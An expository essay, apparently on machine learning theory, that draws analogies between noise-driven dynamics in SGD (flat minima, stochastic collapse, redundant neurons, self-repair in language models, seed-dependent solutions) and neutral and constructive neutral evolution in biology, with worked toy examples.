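The two-weight network has only one example here, with input 1 and target 1. At each step, label noise adds a fresh error to the target, either +δ or −δ with equal probability. Li and colleagues use half the squared error as the loss, which makes it ½(uv − 1)² without the label noise. Its Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to u and v. On the curve uv = 1, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries) is

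u² + v²

This is a measure of sharpness, and it is 16.06 at (4, 0.25) but only 2 at (1, 1).

A network at a small distance z from the curve has a loss of about ½(u² + v²)z². Label noise keeps pushing the weights off the curve, and for small steps the average of z² settles at ηδ²/2 everywhere along it. The fluctuations therefore add on average

(ηδ²/4) × (u² + v²)

to the loss. They cost more where the curve is sharp, so the average gradient points slightly towards flatter parts of the curve. It points the same way whichever side of the curve the weights are on, and the effect builds up from step to step. In one step the weights move by η times this slope, which is η²δ²/4 times the slope of u² + v² along the curve. Li and colleagues prove a general result for label noise that gives the same rate.

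This rate implies that u² − v² shrinks by a fraction η²δ² per step, which ordinary algebra can confirm. If r is the network's error on the noisy target, SGD changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. Squaring both and subtracting gives

new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²r²)

On the curve, r² equals δ², so the fraction is η²δ², as the theorem predicts. (The informal sketch in the paper's introduction gives twice the correct speed.) With exact labels, r is zero on the curve, so a network at (4, 0.25) stays there.

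Movement along the curve is slow compared with the approach to it. With a step size of 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the distance to the curve halves in about 4 steps near (4, 0.25) and about 34 near (1, 1). But u² − v² takes about 28,000 steps to halve, which brings the network from (4, 0.25) to about (2.84, 0.35) and cuts the sharpness from 16.06 to 8.2. In general, reaching an equal-loss set takes on the order of 1/η steps, and moving a substantial distance along it takes on the order of 1/η². With a step size of 0.001, the approach would take ten times as many steps and the movement along the curve a hundred times as many. In 2020 Blanc and colleagues had already shown that label noise lowers sharpness, but their analysis covered too few steps to follow the weights over a substantial distance.

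For very small steps, the movement under label noise has no random part. Two runs that start at (4, 0.25) with different errors in their targets follow nearly the same path towards (1, 1), whereas drift would send them apart. White noise, by contrast, makes the weights wander at random along the set and also pushes them towards less curvature, as Li and colleagues show. Training by random mutation is equivalent to gradient descent with white noise, so it is also partly directed. A flat minimum has more weight settings of low loss around it than a sharp one, so a network that wanders at random spends more time near flat minima.

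Moving towards flatter settings can change what a network does with new data. Li and colleagues studied a model that receives d numbers and should learn to use only κ of them. The model gives input j the coefficient uⱼ² − vⱼ², so many settings of the weights fit a small training set. If the inputs are all 1 or −1, the sharpness on the equal-loss set is proportional to the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over all inputs. For a given coefficient, the smallest possible uⱼ² + vⱼ² is the coefficient's absolute value. Reducing sharpness therefore favours small coefficients, and the solution with the smallest total absolute value usually sets the coefficients of the irrelevant inputs to zero.

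With label noise and small enough steps, SGD provably learns the correct rule from a number of examples proportional to κ × ln d, where κ is the number of relevant inputs and d is the total number of inputs. This holds for almost any starting weights. For 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, κ × ln d is about 92. Without noise and starting from very large weights, gradient descent needs a number of examples proportional to d. If it has only half as many examples as inputs, its expected error is at least half that of a model that always answers zero. All the weight settings in the equal-loss set fit the training data perfectly, but label noise leads SGD to the one that also gives correct answers on new data.

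Whether the movement is random or directed depends on how much the settings differ in sharpness. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov point out that their network has reached a stage where the loss has the same shape around every point it can reach. The rotations do not change the sharpness, so none of these points is flatter than another. The sharpness does vary along uv = 1, and label noise pushes the network towards (1, 1).

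### Selection created by noise in populations

Biologists derive the same effect from the same mathematics. In 1991 Katzenberger proved a theorem about systems that a strong force holds close to a set of equilibria while weak noise disturbs them. In the limit, the system's motion along the set has a random part, from noise that pushes along the set, and a directed part, from the way the system returns after noise pushes it off. Li and colleagues adapted the theorem to SGD. Parsons and Rogers (2015), in *Dimension reduction for stochastic dynamical systems forced onto a manifold*, derived explicit formulas that let biologists apply it to populations.

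The directed component arises because equal and opposite pushes off the set do not always cancel. After a push upwards, the system may return to the set slightly to the left of where it began, while after an equally likely push downwards it may return far to the right. Parsons and Rogers give three possible reasons: the angle at which the return paths meet the set may change along it, the set may be curved, or the return paths may be curved.

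In the two-weight network, label noise moves the weights toward (1, 1) because the paths they follow back to uv = 1 are curved. Under gradient descent with very small steps, u² − v² stays constant along each path. At (4, 0.25), its value is 15.94. A push from label noise moves the weights along the tangent to the path at that point, which puts them on a different path. A push in either direction reduces u² − v², so the weights return to uv = 1 at a point closer to (1, 1).

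For a population, the set of equilibria may consist of all the mixtures of two equally fit types. Births and deaths quickly correct the total population size when it is too large or too small, while the mixture changes slowly. In *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016) modelled two types of microbe. Producers release a substance that helps all the microbes grow, and non-producers use it without making any. If making the substance doesn't lower the producers' birth rate, the two types have the same birth rate and every mixture is an equilibrium. But a population of producers alone grows larger than one of non-producers.

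Let Nₓ be the size of the population when everyone is a producer, and Nᵧ its size when no one is. The chance that a single mutant eventually takes over is

1/Nᵧ for a producer among non-producers

1/Nₓ for a non-producer among producers

If Nₓ is 1,000 and Nᵧ is 500, a producer has a 0.2% chance of taking over and a non-producer has a 0.1% chance. The smaller population is easier to invade because it fluctuates more. Constable and McKane (2017) call this noise-induced selection in *Exploiting fast-variables to understand population dynamics and evolution*. The term refers to a systematic tendency that noise creates among types that would be equal without it.

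Each invading producer has an advantage, but this does not necessarily make producers more common over long periods. Suppose every individual is equally likely to produce a mutant of the other type. The population of 1,000 then produces twice as many mutants as the population of 500, but each is half as likely to take over. Population size cancels out, as in Kimura's argument, so each type replaces the other equally often. Producers do better when both populations receive equal numbers of invaders, as can happen through migration.

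Noise can even favour a type that selection would otherwise eliminate. If producing the substance slightly lowers the birth rate, a model without noise predicts that non-producers always win. Constable and colleagues found that, with noise, a producer can be more likely to invade than a non-producer if the reduction in birth rate is small enough. In a single well-mixed population, the effects of noise and the lower birth rate are comparable only when the reduction is roughly one over the population size, close to the threshold below which a mutation is effectively neutral. Dividing the population among many connected patches strengthens the advantage that noise gives producers, and Constable and colleagues think it could then matter for real microbes.

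The direction of noise-induced selection can also depend on the environment. *How seed banks evolve in plants* (Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira, 2026) compares plants whose seeds all germinate the next year with mutants whose seeds may stay dormant for several years. Both types produce the same number of seeds and equally fit seedlings. The mutation is less likely to become fixed than an ordinary neutral one if the population is constant or growing, and more likely if it is shrinking. In a constant population, its probability of fixation is of the same order of magnitude as a neutral mutation's, so chance plays a large part in the outcome.

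Noise can therefore produce directed movement in systems other than SGD. In any system that fluctuates around a set of equilibria, noise can make otherwise equal equilibria unequal.

### Robust genotypes and flat minima

The preference for flat minima resembles another result from biology. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen studied how a population spreads over a neutral network when every genotype outside it is much less fit. Some genotypes have more neighbours inside the network than others, so their offspring are more likely to survive a mutation, a property biologists call mutational robustness.

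A neutral network of five genotypes is enough to show the effect. One genotype, the hub, is a single mutation away from each of the other four, the leaves. Each leaf's only neutral mutation leads to the hub, and all its others are harmful.

When mutations are rare, the population moves through the network as a unit. A population at the hub is as likely to move to a given leaf as a population at that leaf is to move to the hub. In the long run it therefore spends equal time at all five genotypes, and its average number of neutral neighbours is

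(4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6

When mutations are common, the population occupies all five genotypes at once. Descendants of the leaves often mutate out of the network and die, while descendants of the hub more often land on another neutral genotype. The hub's share of the population settles at one third and each leaf's at one sixth, so the average rises to

(1/3 × 4) + (4 × 1/6 × 1) = 2

In general, this average is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which genotypes are neighbours. It does not depend on the mutation rate or the population size, as long as their product is much greater than 1.

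van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory with simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, on a neutral network of 51,028 sequences. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, of which an average of 12.0 are neutral. The theory predicts that a large population will gather at sequences with an average of 15.7, and the simulated populations did so from every starting sequence tried. In smaller populations the average was lower, and it reached the predicted value when the product of population size and mutation rate was about 500.

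A flat minimum is robust in a similar sense, since small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, but the theory of mutational robustness does not explain why SGD moves towards flat minima. Robust genotypes become common because they lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, which requires many competing lineages. A population that moves as a single lineage spends as much time at fragile genotypes as at robust ones. SGD has only one set of weights, yet label noise moves them towards flatter minima because of the way the weights return to the equal-loss set.

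### Dead and duplicate neurons

Noise can also push a network into what Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023, *Stochastic Collapse*) call invariant sets, regions of weight space that SGD never leaves once it has entered, whatever the batches and the step size. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero and its activation function maps zero to zero, every training example gives a zero gradient for those weights, so the neuron stays dead. If two neurons in a layer have exactly the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same updates and remain duplicates.

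SGD almost never starts at such a setting, but noise can move it closer to one. The two-weight network is a single neuron, which is dead at (0, 0). Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the label noise has δ = 5, so that the target is 6 or −4 with equal probability. If u and v are equal and very small, each step multiplies both by about 1.6 when the target is 6 and by about 0.6 when it is −4. One step of each kind multiplies the weights by about 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so a typical run shrinks towards zero. The average over many runs still grows, by a factor of about 1.1 per step, because of a few runs that happen to get the target 6 unusually often.

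For small steps, this network collapses towards (0, 0) when

ηδ²/2 > 1

Chen and colleagues derived a general version of this condition, in which the 1 on the right becomes a measure of how strongly the target depends on the input. The neuron survives if this signal is strong compared with the noise. In the talk *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, Ganguli (2023) compared the process to particles on a mountain with hot slopes and a very cold summit. The heat knocks the particles about until they reach the summit, where they freeze even though the slope would carry them down.

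The collapse can raise the loss. At (0, 0), the two-weight network always outputs zero, and its loss on the correct target is 0.5 instead of zero. The point is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. In this kind of collapse, noise overcomes the slope of the loss rather than moving the weights among points of equal loss.

Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted two neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than about 10% of their size, and a neuron as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer. After training, several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. In VGG-16, the number of distinct neurons relative to layer size fell sharply where the layers double in width. Larger steps generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts.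 The effect of batch size was more complicated, although the theory suggests that smaller batches should cause more collapse.

They also trained with a large step size for different lengths of time before reducing it tenfold. Longer training at the large step size left fewer distinct neurons and led to higher accuracy on new images after the reduction, even though the loss and accuracy had levelled off long before then. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the collapse, which they say stops the network from fitting weak patterns that are mostly noise. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but longer training at a large step size may also change the network in other ways.

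Collapse resembles fixation in some respects. Both reduce variety, and both end where the noise disappears. The variance of genetic drift, p(1 − p)/2N, is zero once a variant is lost or fixed, and gradient noise cannot revive a dead neuron or separate exact duplicates. Drift can also fix a slightly harmful variant when selection is weak compared with chance, much as SGD can stay near a saddle when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

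However, a population loses a variant completely, whereas SGD usually only approaches an invariant set. Each step multiplies a collapsing neuron's weights by some factor, so they shrink toward zero without reaching it, at least in exact arithmetic. If the step size in the example drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the factors become 1.06 and 0.96. Their product is above 1, so the weights grow again. Starting from one millionth, they would take about 1,600 steps to return to a normal size. Chen and colleagues use this delay to explain why a long period of large steps has lasting effects.

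Collapse is better compared with absorbing states in general than with fixation, which is one example of them. Fixation happens in a population of any finite size, while collapse requires enough noise to overcome the signal. And when two neurons become duplicates, neither has replaced the other by leaving more copies.

### When "neutral" is the right word

Two weight settings with equal loss are neutral in Kimura's sense only if noise doesn't make training favor one over the other. Plain SGD favors neither if some operation turns one setting into the other, leaves the loss on every example unchanged and preserves all distances in weight space. Reordering the neurons in a layer meets these conditions, and so does rotating the hidden activity in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network. In the two-weight network, swapping u and v turns (4, 0.25) into (0.25, 4), and changing both signs turns (1,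 1) into (−1, −1). If training is equally likely to start from a setting or its counterpart, it is equally likely to end at either of the two corresponding results, so the difference between them is neutral.

Rescaling does not meet the conditions. Dividing u by 4 and multiplying v by 4 turns (4, 0.25) into (1, 1) and leaves the function unchanged, but it stretches some distances in weight space and shrinks others. SGD therefore behaves differently at the two settings when there is noise, and label noise moves it from one to the other. The settings are neutral with respect to the loss but not with respect to training. A dead neuron that raises the loss is not neutral in either sense.

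With exact labels and no penalty, the weights stop moving when they reach the curve, so drift does not explain whether a run ends at (4, 0.25) or (1, 1), even though one could call the two points neutral.

Even when noise has a direction, its effect may be too weak to matter within a training run. With a step size of 0.001 and δ = 0.1, a million steps of label noise reduce u² − v² by only 1%. A network that reached the curve at (4, 0.25) would still be almost exactly there, so the difference between the two settings would be effectively neutral for that run. Over 100 million steps, the reduction would be 63%, and the difference would no longer be neutral.

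## Constructive neutral evolution and needless dependence between parts

Neutral changes can make a system more complicated by making its parts depend on one another. In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus named this process constructive neutral evolution. If something similar happens in training, a network could come to depend on parts that never helped to lower its loss.

### How a useless contact becomes necessary

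Catherall-Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, explain the process with two proteins, A and B, which have separate jobs but happen to stick together. Accidental contacts like this are common, and by recent estimates may make up as many as 20% of all contacts between human proteins. A can come to depend on B as follows:

1. Contact with B happens to hold A in shape. A does not need this help, so it is an excess capacity, meaning an ability that selection never favoured and that the cell could lose without harm.
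2. A mutation damages A so that it could not keep its shape alone. The mutation would normally be harmful, but B's support makes it harmless.
3. The mutation is now neutral, so genetic drift can carry it to fixation.
4. More mutations of the same kind follow. Many changes can weaken a protein and few can restore it, so A is more likely to get weaker than to recover.
5. A no longer works without B, and purifying selection removes any mutation that separates them.

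*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) points out that "neutral" here means effectively neutral, so slightly harmful mutations can also take part.

Biologists call the process a ratchet because dependence is gained more easily than it is lost. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that the theory is still mostly verbal, but Kimura's argument gives a simple quantitative version. Suppose mutations that make A depend on B arise 100 times as often as mutations that undo the dependence, and both are neutral while B is present. Since neutral mutations become fixed at the rate they arise, A depends on B about 99% of the time in the long run.

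Drift alone is as likely to make an organism simpler as more complex. The direction comes from the bias in mutation. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit add that if simplifying mutations were more common than complicating ones, the same process would make organisms simpler.

### Duplicated genes and edited RNA

Gene duplication easily creates excess capacity, because one copy can fail while the other still works. Suppose a gene has two functions, mutations can disable either one in either copy, and the first mutation disables function 1 in copy A. Purifying selection now protects function 1 in copy B, but either copy can still lose function 2. If copy A loses it, copy A is useless and the organism is back to one working gene, but if copy B loses it, each copy has one function left and the organism needs both.

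These outcomes are equally likely, so half of such duplications would end in mutual dependence. But some mutations disable a whole copy at once, and if these are as common as mutations that disable a particular function in that copy, the proportion falls to two in nine.

A more elaborate case is RNA editing in trypanosomes, a group of single-celled parasites. Cells copy a gene into RNA before they make a protein from it. In *Trypanosoma brucei*, many of the RNA copies from the mitochondria do not encode a working protein until the cell corrects them. According to Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, more than 1,000 small guide RNAs and 70 proteins make these corrections by inserting or deleting the letter U at over 3,000 places. The corrections only restore what the genes encoded before mutations damaged them.

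The biologists Covello and Gray proposed a neutral explanation for RNA editing in 1993. In their account, enzymes that already served other functions combined with the first guide RNAs and could then edit RNA at many places. Deletions in the genes became harmless because editing could correct them in the RNA. Deletions were also more common than insertions, and they built up until the cell could not survive without editing. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues find this account plausible but acknowledge that it rests more on logic than on evidence.

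### A ring with an extra protein

Biologists can test such accounts by rebuilding ancient proteins. *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith et al., 2012) does this for the V-ATPase, a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. The pump includes a ring of proteins, which in animals and most other organisms with complex cells contains two kinds, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi have a third, Vma11, and their pump fails if any of the three is missing. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from one gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, which lived about 800 million years ago.

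Finnigan and colleagues inferred the ancestral proteins from 139 present-day sequences, made genes for them and put the genes into yeast that lacked its own versions. Yeast with a broken pump can't grow in a lot of calcium chloride, so growth showed whether the ancient proteins worked. The protein from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. But of its two descendants, one could replace only Vma3 and the other only Vma11.

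The ancestral protein could sit on either side of Vma16, but each of its two descendants works on only one side, so a complete ring now requires both. When Finnigan and colleagues introduced historical mutations into the ancestral protein one at a time, one mutation abolished its ability to replace Vma3 and another greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11. Two simple losses can therefore account for most of the new dependence.

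*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications like this one. (It also notes that the ring has eight proteins, not the six that Finnigan and colleagues assumed, which doesn't affect their argument.) So many repetitions suggest that the change happens easily, although repeated selection for specialised proteins could also explain them.

The experiment does not establish that the mutations spread by drift. The mutation that stopped the ancestral protein from replacing Vma3 also made it a better replacement for Vma11, so specialisation may have been useful. Finnigan and colleagues accept this possibility but know of no evidence that Vma11 gained a new function. A growth test could also miss a small benefit that selection could still act on. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, Doolittle (2012) concedes that nobody can rule out a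 subtle advantage but considers neutrality the most justifiable default hypothesis.

### Explanations that rely on selection

Selection can also explain why duplicated genes divide up their functions. A single gene with two functions may be unable to perform both well, and duplication allows each copy to specialise. In *Parallel reorganization of protein function in the spindle checkpoint pathway*, Nguyen Ba, Strome and colleagues (2017) note that the adaptive and neutral explanations both predict complementary losses, so biologists have to measure fitness to tell them apart. They studied duplicates of a gene that helps to control cell division, and the evolutionary paths appeared neutral in the laboratory. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues recount a reconstruction of haemoglobin in which the step from single proteins to pairs may have been neutral, but the step from pairs to groups of four was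 immediately beneficial.

The two accounts of RNA editing disagree about the order of events. In the adaptive account, the genes were damaged first, and selection then favoured a way of correcting the RNA. The damage might have spread while oxygen was scarce, when faults in mitochondria mattered less. Supporters of constructive neutral evolution find this order implausible, because selection would normally remove the damaged genes before a remedy evolved. The accounts can also be combined. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think selection probably improved the editing machinery after neutral evolution had made it necessary.

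The spliceosome probably has a mixed history too. It consists of five RNAs and over a hundred proteins, and it cuts stretches called introns out of RNA. It descends from introns that could cut themselves out. Vosseberg and Snel (2017), in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, argue that selection and neutral evolution both shaped it, but that neutral evolution was mainly responsible for its complexity. They also report that it became simpler in some species with streamlined genomes, so the growth in complexity can be reversed.

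Catherall-Ostler and Dixit want to extend the theory to animal behaviour. One behaviour might happen to protect an animal from the effects of a mutation in a second behaviour, and the first would then become necessary. Their example of apparently needless complexity is the ritual that stingless bees perform before the queen lays an egg. In one species, workers bow to the queen and she taps them on the head. The workers then tremble and dart in and out of the cell where the egg will go. In other species, the queen and workers push or grasp each other. The ritual may coordinate egg-laying with the workers' tasks or help the queen dominate them, but neither function seems to need so many steps.

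The evidence from bees fits drift better than it fits this theory. Queens often manage to lay eggs among workers of another species, which suggests that many of the steps are dispensable, whereas constructive neutral evolution should have made them necessary.

### Two neurons that share one output

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that applies constructive neutral evolution by name to networks trained by gradient descent. The closest work, such as Galván's, applies Kimura's neutral theory to networks that evolve by mutation and selection. A toy network can at least illustrate where the comparison between constructive neutral evolution and training holds.

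Suppose that two hidden neurons always compute the same feature, h, and that the target is h itself. The output is (a₁ + a₂)h, where a₁ and a₂ are the neurons' output weights. With m for the average of h², the loss is

L = m(a₁ + a₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever a₁ + a₂ = 1, but the effect of removing a neuron varies along this line:

| Output weights | Loss | Loss without neuron 1 | Loss without neuron 2 | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
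|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25m | 0.25m | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1.7, −0.7) | 0 | 2.89m | 0.49m | 3.38 | 2.4 |

The second neuron can be removed at (1, 0), but the network needs both neurons at (0.5, 0.5), even though its loss is no lower there. The biological theory explains this kind of needless dependence, but the network can't develop it in the same way. A cell can often tolerate having more of a protein than it needs, so two full copies of a gene can each lose half their activity, one after the other, without harm. In the toy network, too much output is as bad as too little, so changing one weight alone always moves the network off the line and raises the loss.

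The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is 2m(a₁ + a₂ − 1), so gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.1, −0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4). If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, more than 99% of runs end with both weights between 0.3 and 0.7. Most runs therefore produce a network that depends on both neurons, and this dependence develops while the loss is falling, without any drift.

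Batch noise and label noise do not change this, because they also push both weights equally. Training by random mutation, the method that Whitelam and colleagues analysed, would let the weights wander along the line. Between (1, 0) and (0, 1), removing a neuron raises the loss by less than 0.01m only if that neuron's weight is below 0.1, and one of the two weights is that small on 20% of the stretch. As in biology, more settings have dependence than lack it, but the network can wander out of dependence as easily as it wandered in.

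Reversing the dependence is usually harder for genes than for networks. One damaged copy would have to regain its full function through a rare mutation before the organism could lose the other. In a network, gradient steps can raise a₁ while lowering a₂ and keep the loss close to zero throughout. The loss itself doesn't drive this change, but a small penalty on a₂² alone would take the network from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0).

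An ordinary penalty on the squares of both output weights has the opposite effect. The sum of squares is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1 at (1, 0), so the penalty favours sharing, and the dependence is selected rather than neutral. If the penalty is λ(a₁² + a₂²), the difference between the weights shrinks by a fraction 2ηλ per step. With η and λ both at 0.01, it halves in about 3,500 steps. A penalty on absolute values favours neither setting, because their sum is 1 at both.

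Sharing work between neurons is also neutral under the squared penalty if the penalty covers trainable incoming weights. Treat each neuron as the earlier two-weight network, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. If one neuron does all the work, the penalty is smallest at u = v = 1, where u² + v² is 2. If two neurons each do half, the penalty is smallest when all four weights are about 0.71, and the squares again add up to 2.

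The closest match to the biological process requires a loss that allows excess capacity. Some classifiers have such a loss, which is zero whenever the output is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a₁ + a₂ = 1 and the network starts at (1, 1), where it could lose either neuron. A weak squared penalty shrinks both weights to 0.5, where the loss stops them from shrinking further. The network now needs both neurons, and the loss preserves this dependence much as purifying selection would. But the weights shrink because of the penalty rather than drift. Noise can also have the opposite effect, since stochastic collapse removes neurons instead of making them necessary.

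### Self-repair in language models

Language models have something like excess capacity. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next token. An attention head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct token. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which researchers call self-repair.

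In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model with 7 billion weights compensates for a disabled layer, using 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score.

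It isn't obvious why training would produce backups for failures that never happen in use. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that silences parts at random. Dropout does favour sharing in the toy network, where silencing one of the two neurons at random gives an average loss of 0.5m at (1, 0) but only 0.25m at (0.5, 0.5). However, the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break parts of a network during training, which would make backups useful, but they stress that nobody has tested this idea.

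Self-repair is also less consistent than the average suggests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and the score sometimes rose.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size before the model computes its scores. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the running total may be smaller, so LayerNorm might scale up what remains by 2%. The score is then 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so removing the head lowers it by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Averaged over many layers, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. This part of the effect follows from the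 arithmetic of LayerNorm, so it can be explained without backups.

Another part of the effect comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer has anything to cancel. Rushing and Nanda suggest that much self-repair may be a by-product of other mechanisms. They also suggest that each layer corrects whatever error the earlier layers have left, so a later head can do a job that an earlier one missed. They note that some heads with basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

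*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) supports the view that the reaction is part of normal operation. It examined a task in which GPT-2, a small language model, has to complete a sentence with the right name. Weakening the main heads in four equal stages raised the output of the known backup heads by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15%. The backups also contributed slightly to the answer while the main heads were intact.

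In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that, as a general rule, a part's effect is a fixed amount plus a constant multiple of the signal it responds to. If the multiple is negative, the part always opposes the signal, and removing the signal only removes what the part was opposing. They found that 68 of the 81 directions of activity they tested in four models followed this rule. The almost equal steps in GPT-2 are at least consistent with it.

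A backup could make damage to another part harmless, as B does for A. But self-repair is usually incomplete, so the damage would still raise the loss and gradient descent would tend to reverse it, whereas the biological process needs damage that selection does not act against. The experiments also concern what happens after an intervention, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes from the existence of different weight settings with the same loss. They do not show that a network could have reached the same loss without its backups.

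### Parts that cancel each other

Cancellation is a better candidate for needless dependence. At (1.7, −0.7) in the toy network, the second neuron only corrects an excess produced by the first. Removing it raises the loss to 0.49m, yet a network at (1, 0) does the same job without it. *On causal roles and selected effects* describes a similar case in biology, in which one gene's product neutralises a toxin made by another gene. Deleting the antitoxin gene alone is harmful, but deleting both genes is harmless. If the antitoxin activity existed before the toxin did, selection may never have favoured it.

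Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found widespread cancellation between layers' outputs in five of seven families of language models. They compared the directions of the outputs that layers add to the running total, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Outputs from neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while those from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or similar. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

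In one model, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger even though the training included a penalty on large weights. In the toy network, such a penalty would remove the cancellation, because the sum of squares is 3.38 at (1.7, −0.7) and 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5). The pattern's growth despite the penalty suggests that it helps to lower the loss. This evidence is not conclusive, because a penalty on weights does not directly penalise opposing outputs in a large nonlinear network. Patrawala and colleagues think that each layer produces candidate features and the next one removes those that don't suit the context.

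GPT-2 and Phi are the two families without the pattern. Biologists often infer constructive neutral evolution when a related species does equally well with a simpler version of some feature. The same inference would be weak here, because both families differ from the others in design, and GPT-2 is also much less capable. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that both families may lack the pattern because they use dropout.

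### Vestigial attention heads

Saphra describes how a trained network might come to depend on a part it no longer uses. In her hypothetical example, BERT's grammatical attention heads appear early in training, and the model later develops a better way of handling grammar. By then, other parts of the network may have become entangled with the heads, some producing noise and others cancelling it. The heads would be vestigial, like the human tailbone, but removing them would upset this balance and damage performance.

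Like constructive neutral evolution, this would produce dependence without a present benefit, although the heads would have been useful at first. It is not known to have happened in BERT. Chen, Saphra and colleagues found that suppressing the grammatical pattern during training raised the loss, which suggests that these particular heads do matter.

Gradient descent could in principle remove a vestigial head by shrinking it and the parts that cancel its noise at the same time. Evolution could seldom do this with single mutations. In practice, the shrinking may take too long. In the toy network with a squared penalty, the difference between the two weights halves in about 3,500 steps when η and λ are both 0.01, but in about 35 million steps when η is 0.001 and λ is 0.00001. With the smaller values, a million steps would leave the cancelling weights almost unchanged from (1.7, −0.7).

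## What differs between repeated training runs, and which source of chance decides it

If the loss does not determine a feature of a trained network, the feature should vary when researchers train the same kind of network again. The seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the examples, so comparing runs with different seeds can show that a feature varies, but not which of these two sources of chance determined it.

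### Frequencies for addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later, after around 10,000 passes through the data, learned to add the others. Its final method has three steps:

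1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the positions of a and b to get the position of a + b.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, because only the correct answer scores high at all of them. There are 56 distinct frequencies available, since k and 113 − k give the same cosines.

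Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four more seeds. All five networks used this method, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies | Loss on pairs not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ |

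Removing a repeat run's own frequencies raised its loss to at least 6.5, worse than the 4.7 of random guessing. Each network therefore depends on its own frequencies, although other networks do just as well with different ones. Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appear in two runs each. If each run's frequencies were drawn at random from the 56, there would be about 2.8 such repeats on average.

This evenness arises because doubling every number modulo 113 turns correct sums into correct sums (3 + 5 = 8 becomes 6 + 10 = 16) and one frequency into another, so no single frequency has an advantage on the complete table of sums. Doubling only reorders the weights attached to the inputs and outputs, so it also preserves distances in weight space. The choice of a single frequency is therefore neutral with respect to training as well as loss. The argument is only approximate for a random 30% of the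 table, and it does not show whether three frequencies are as good as five or whether every combination of the same size is equally good.

Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every step, so there was no gradient noise. The differences between runs must come from the initial weights or, if the seed also selected the training pairs, from that selection.

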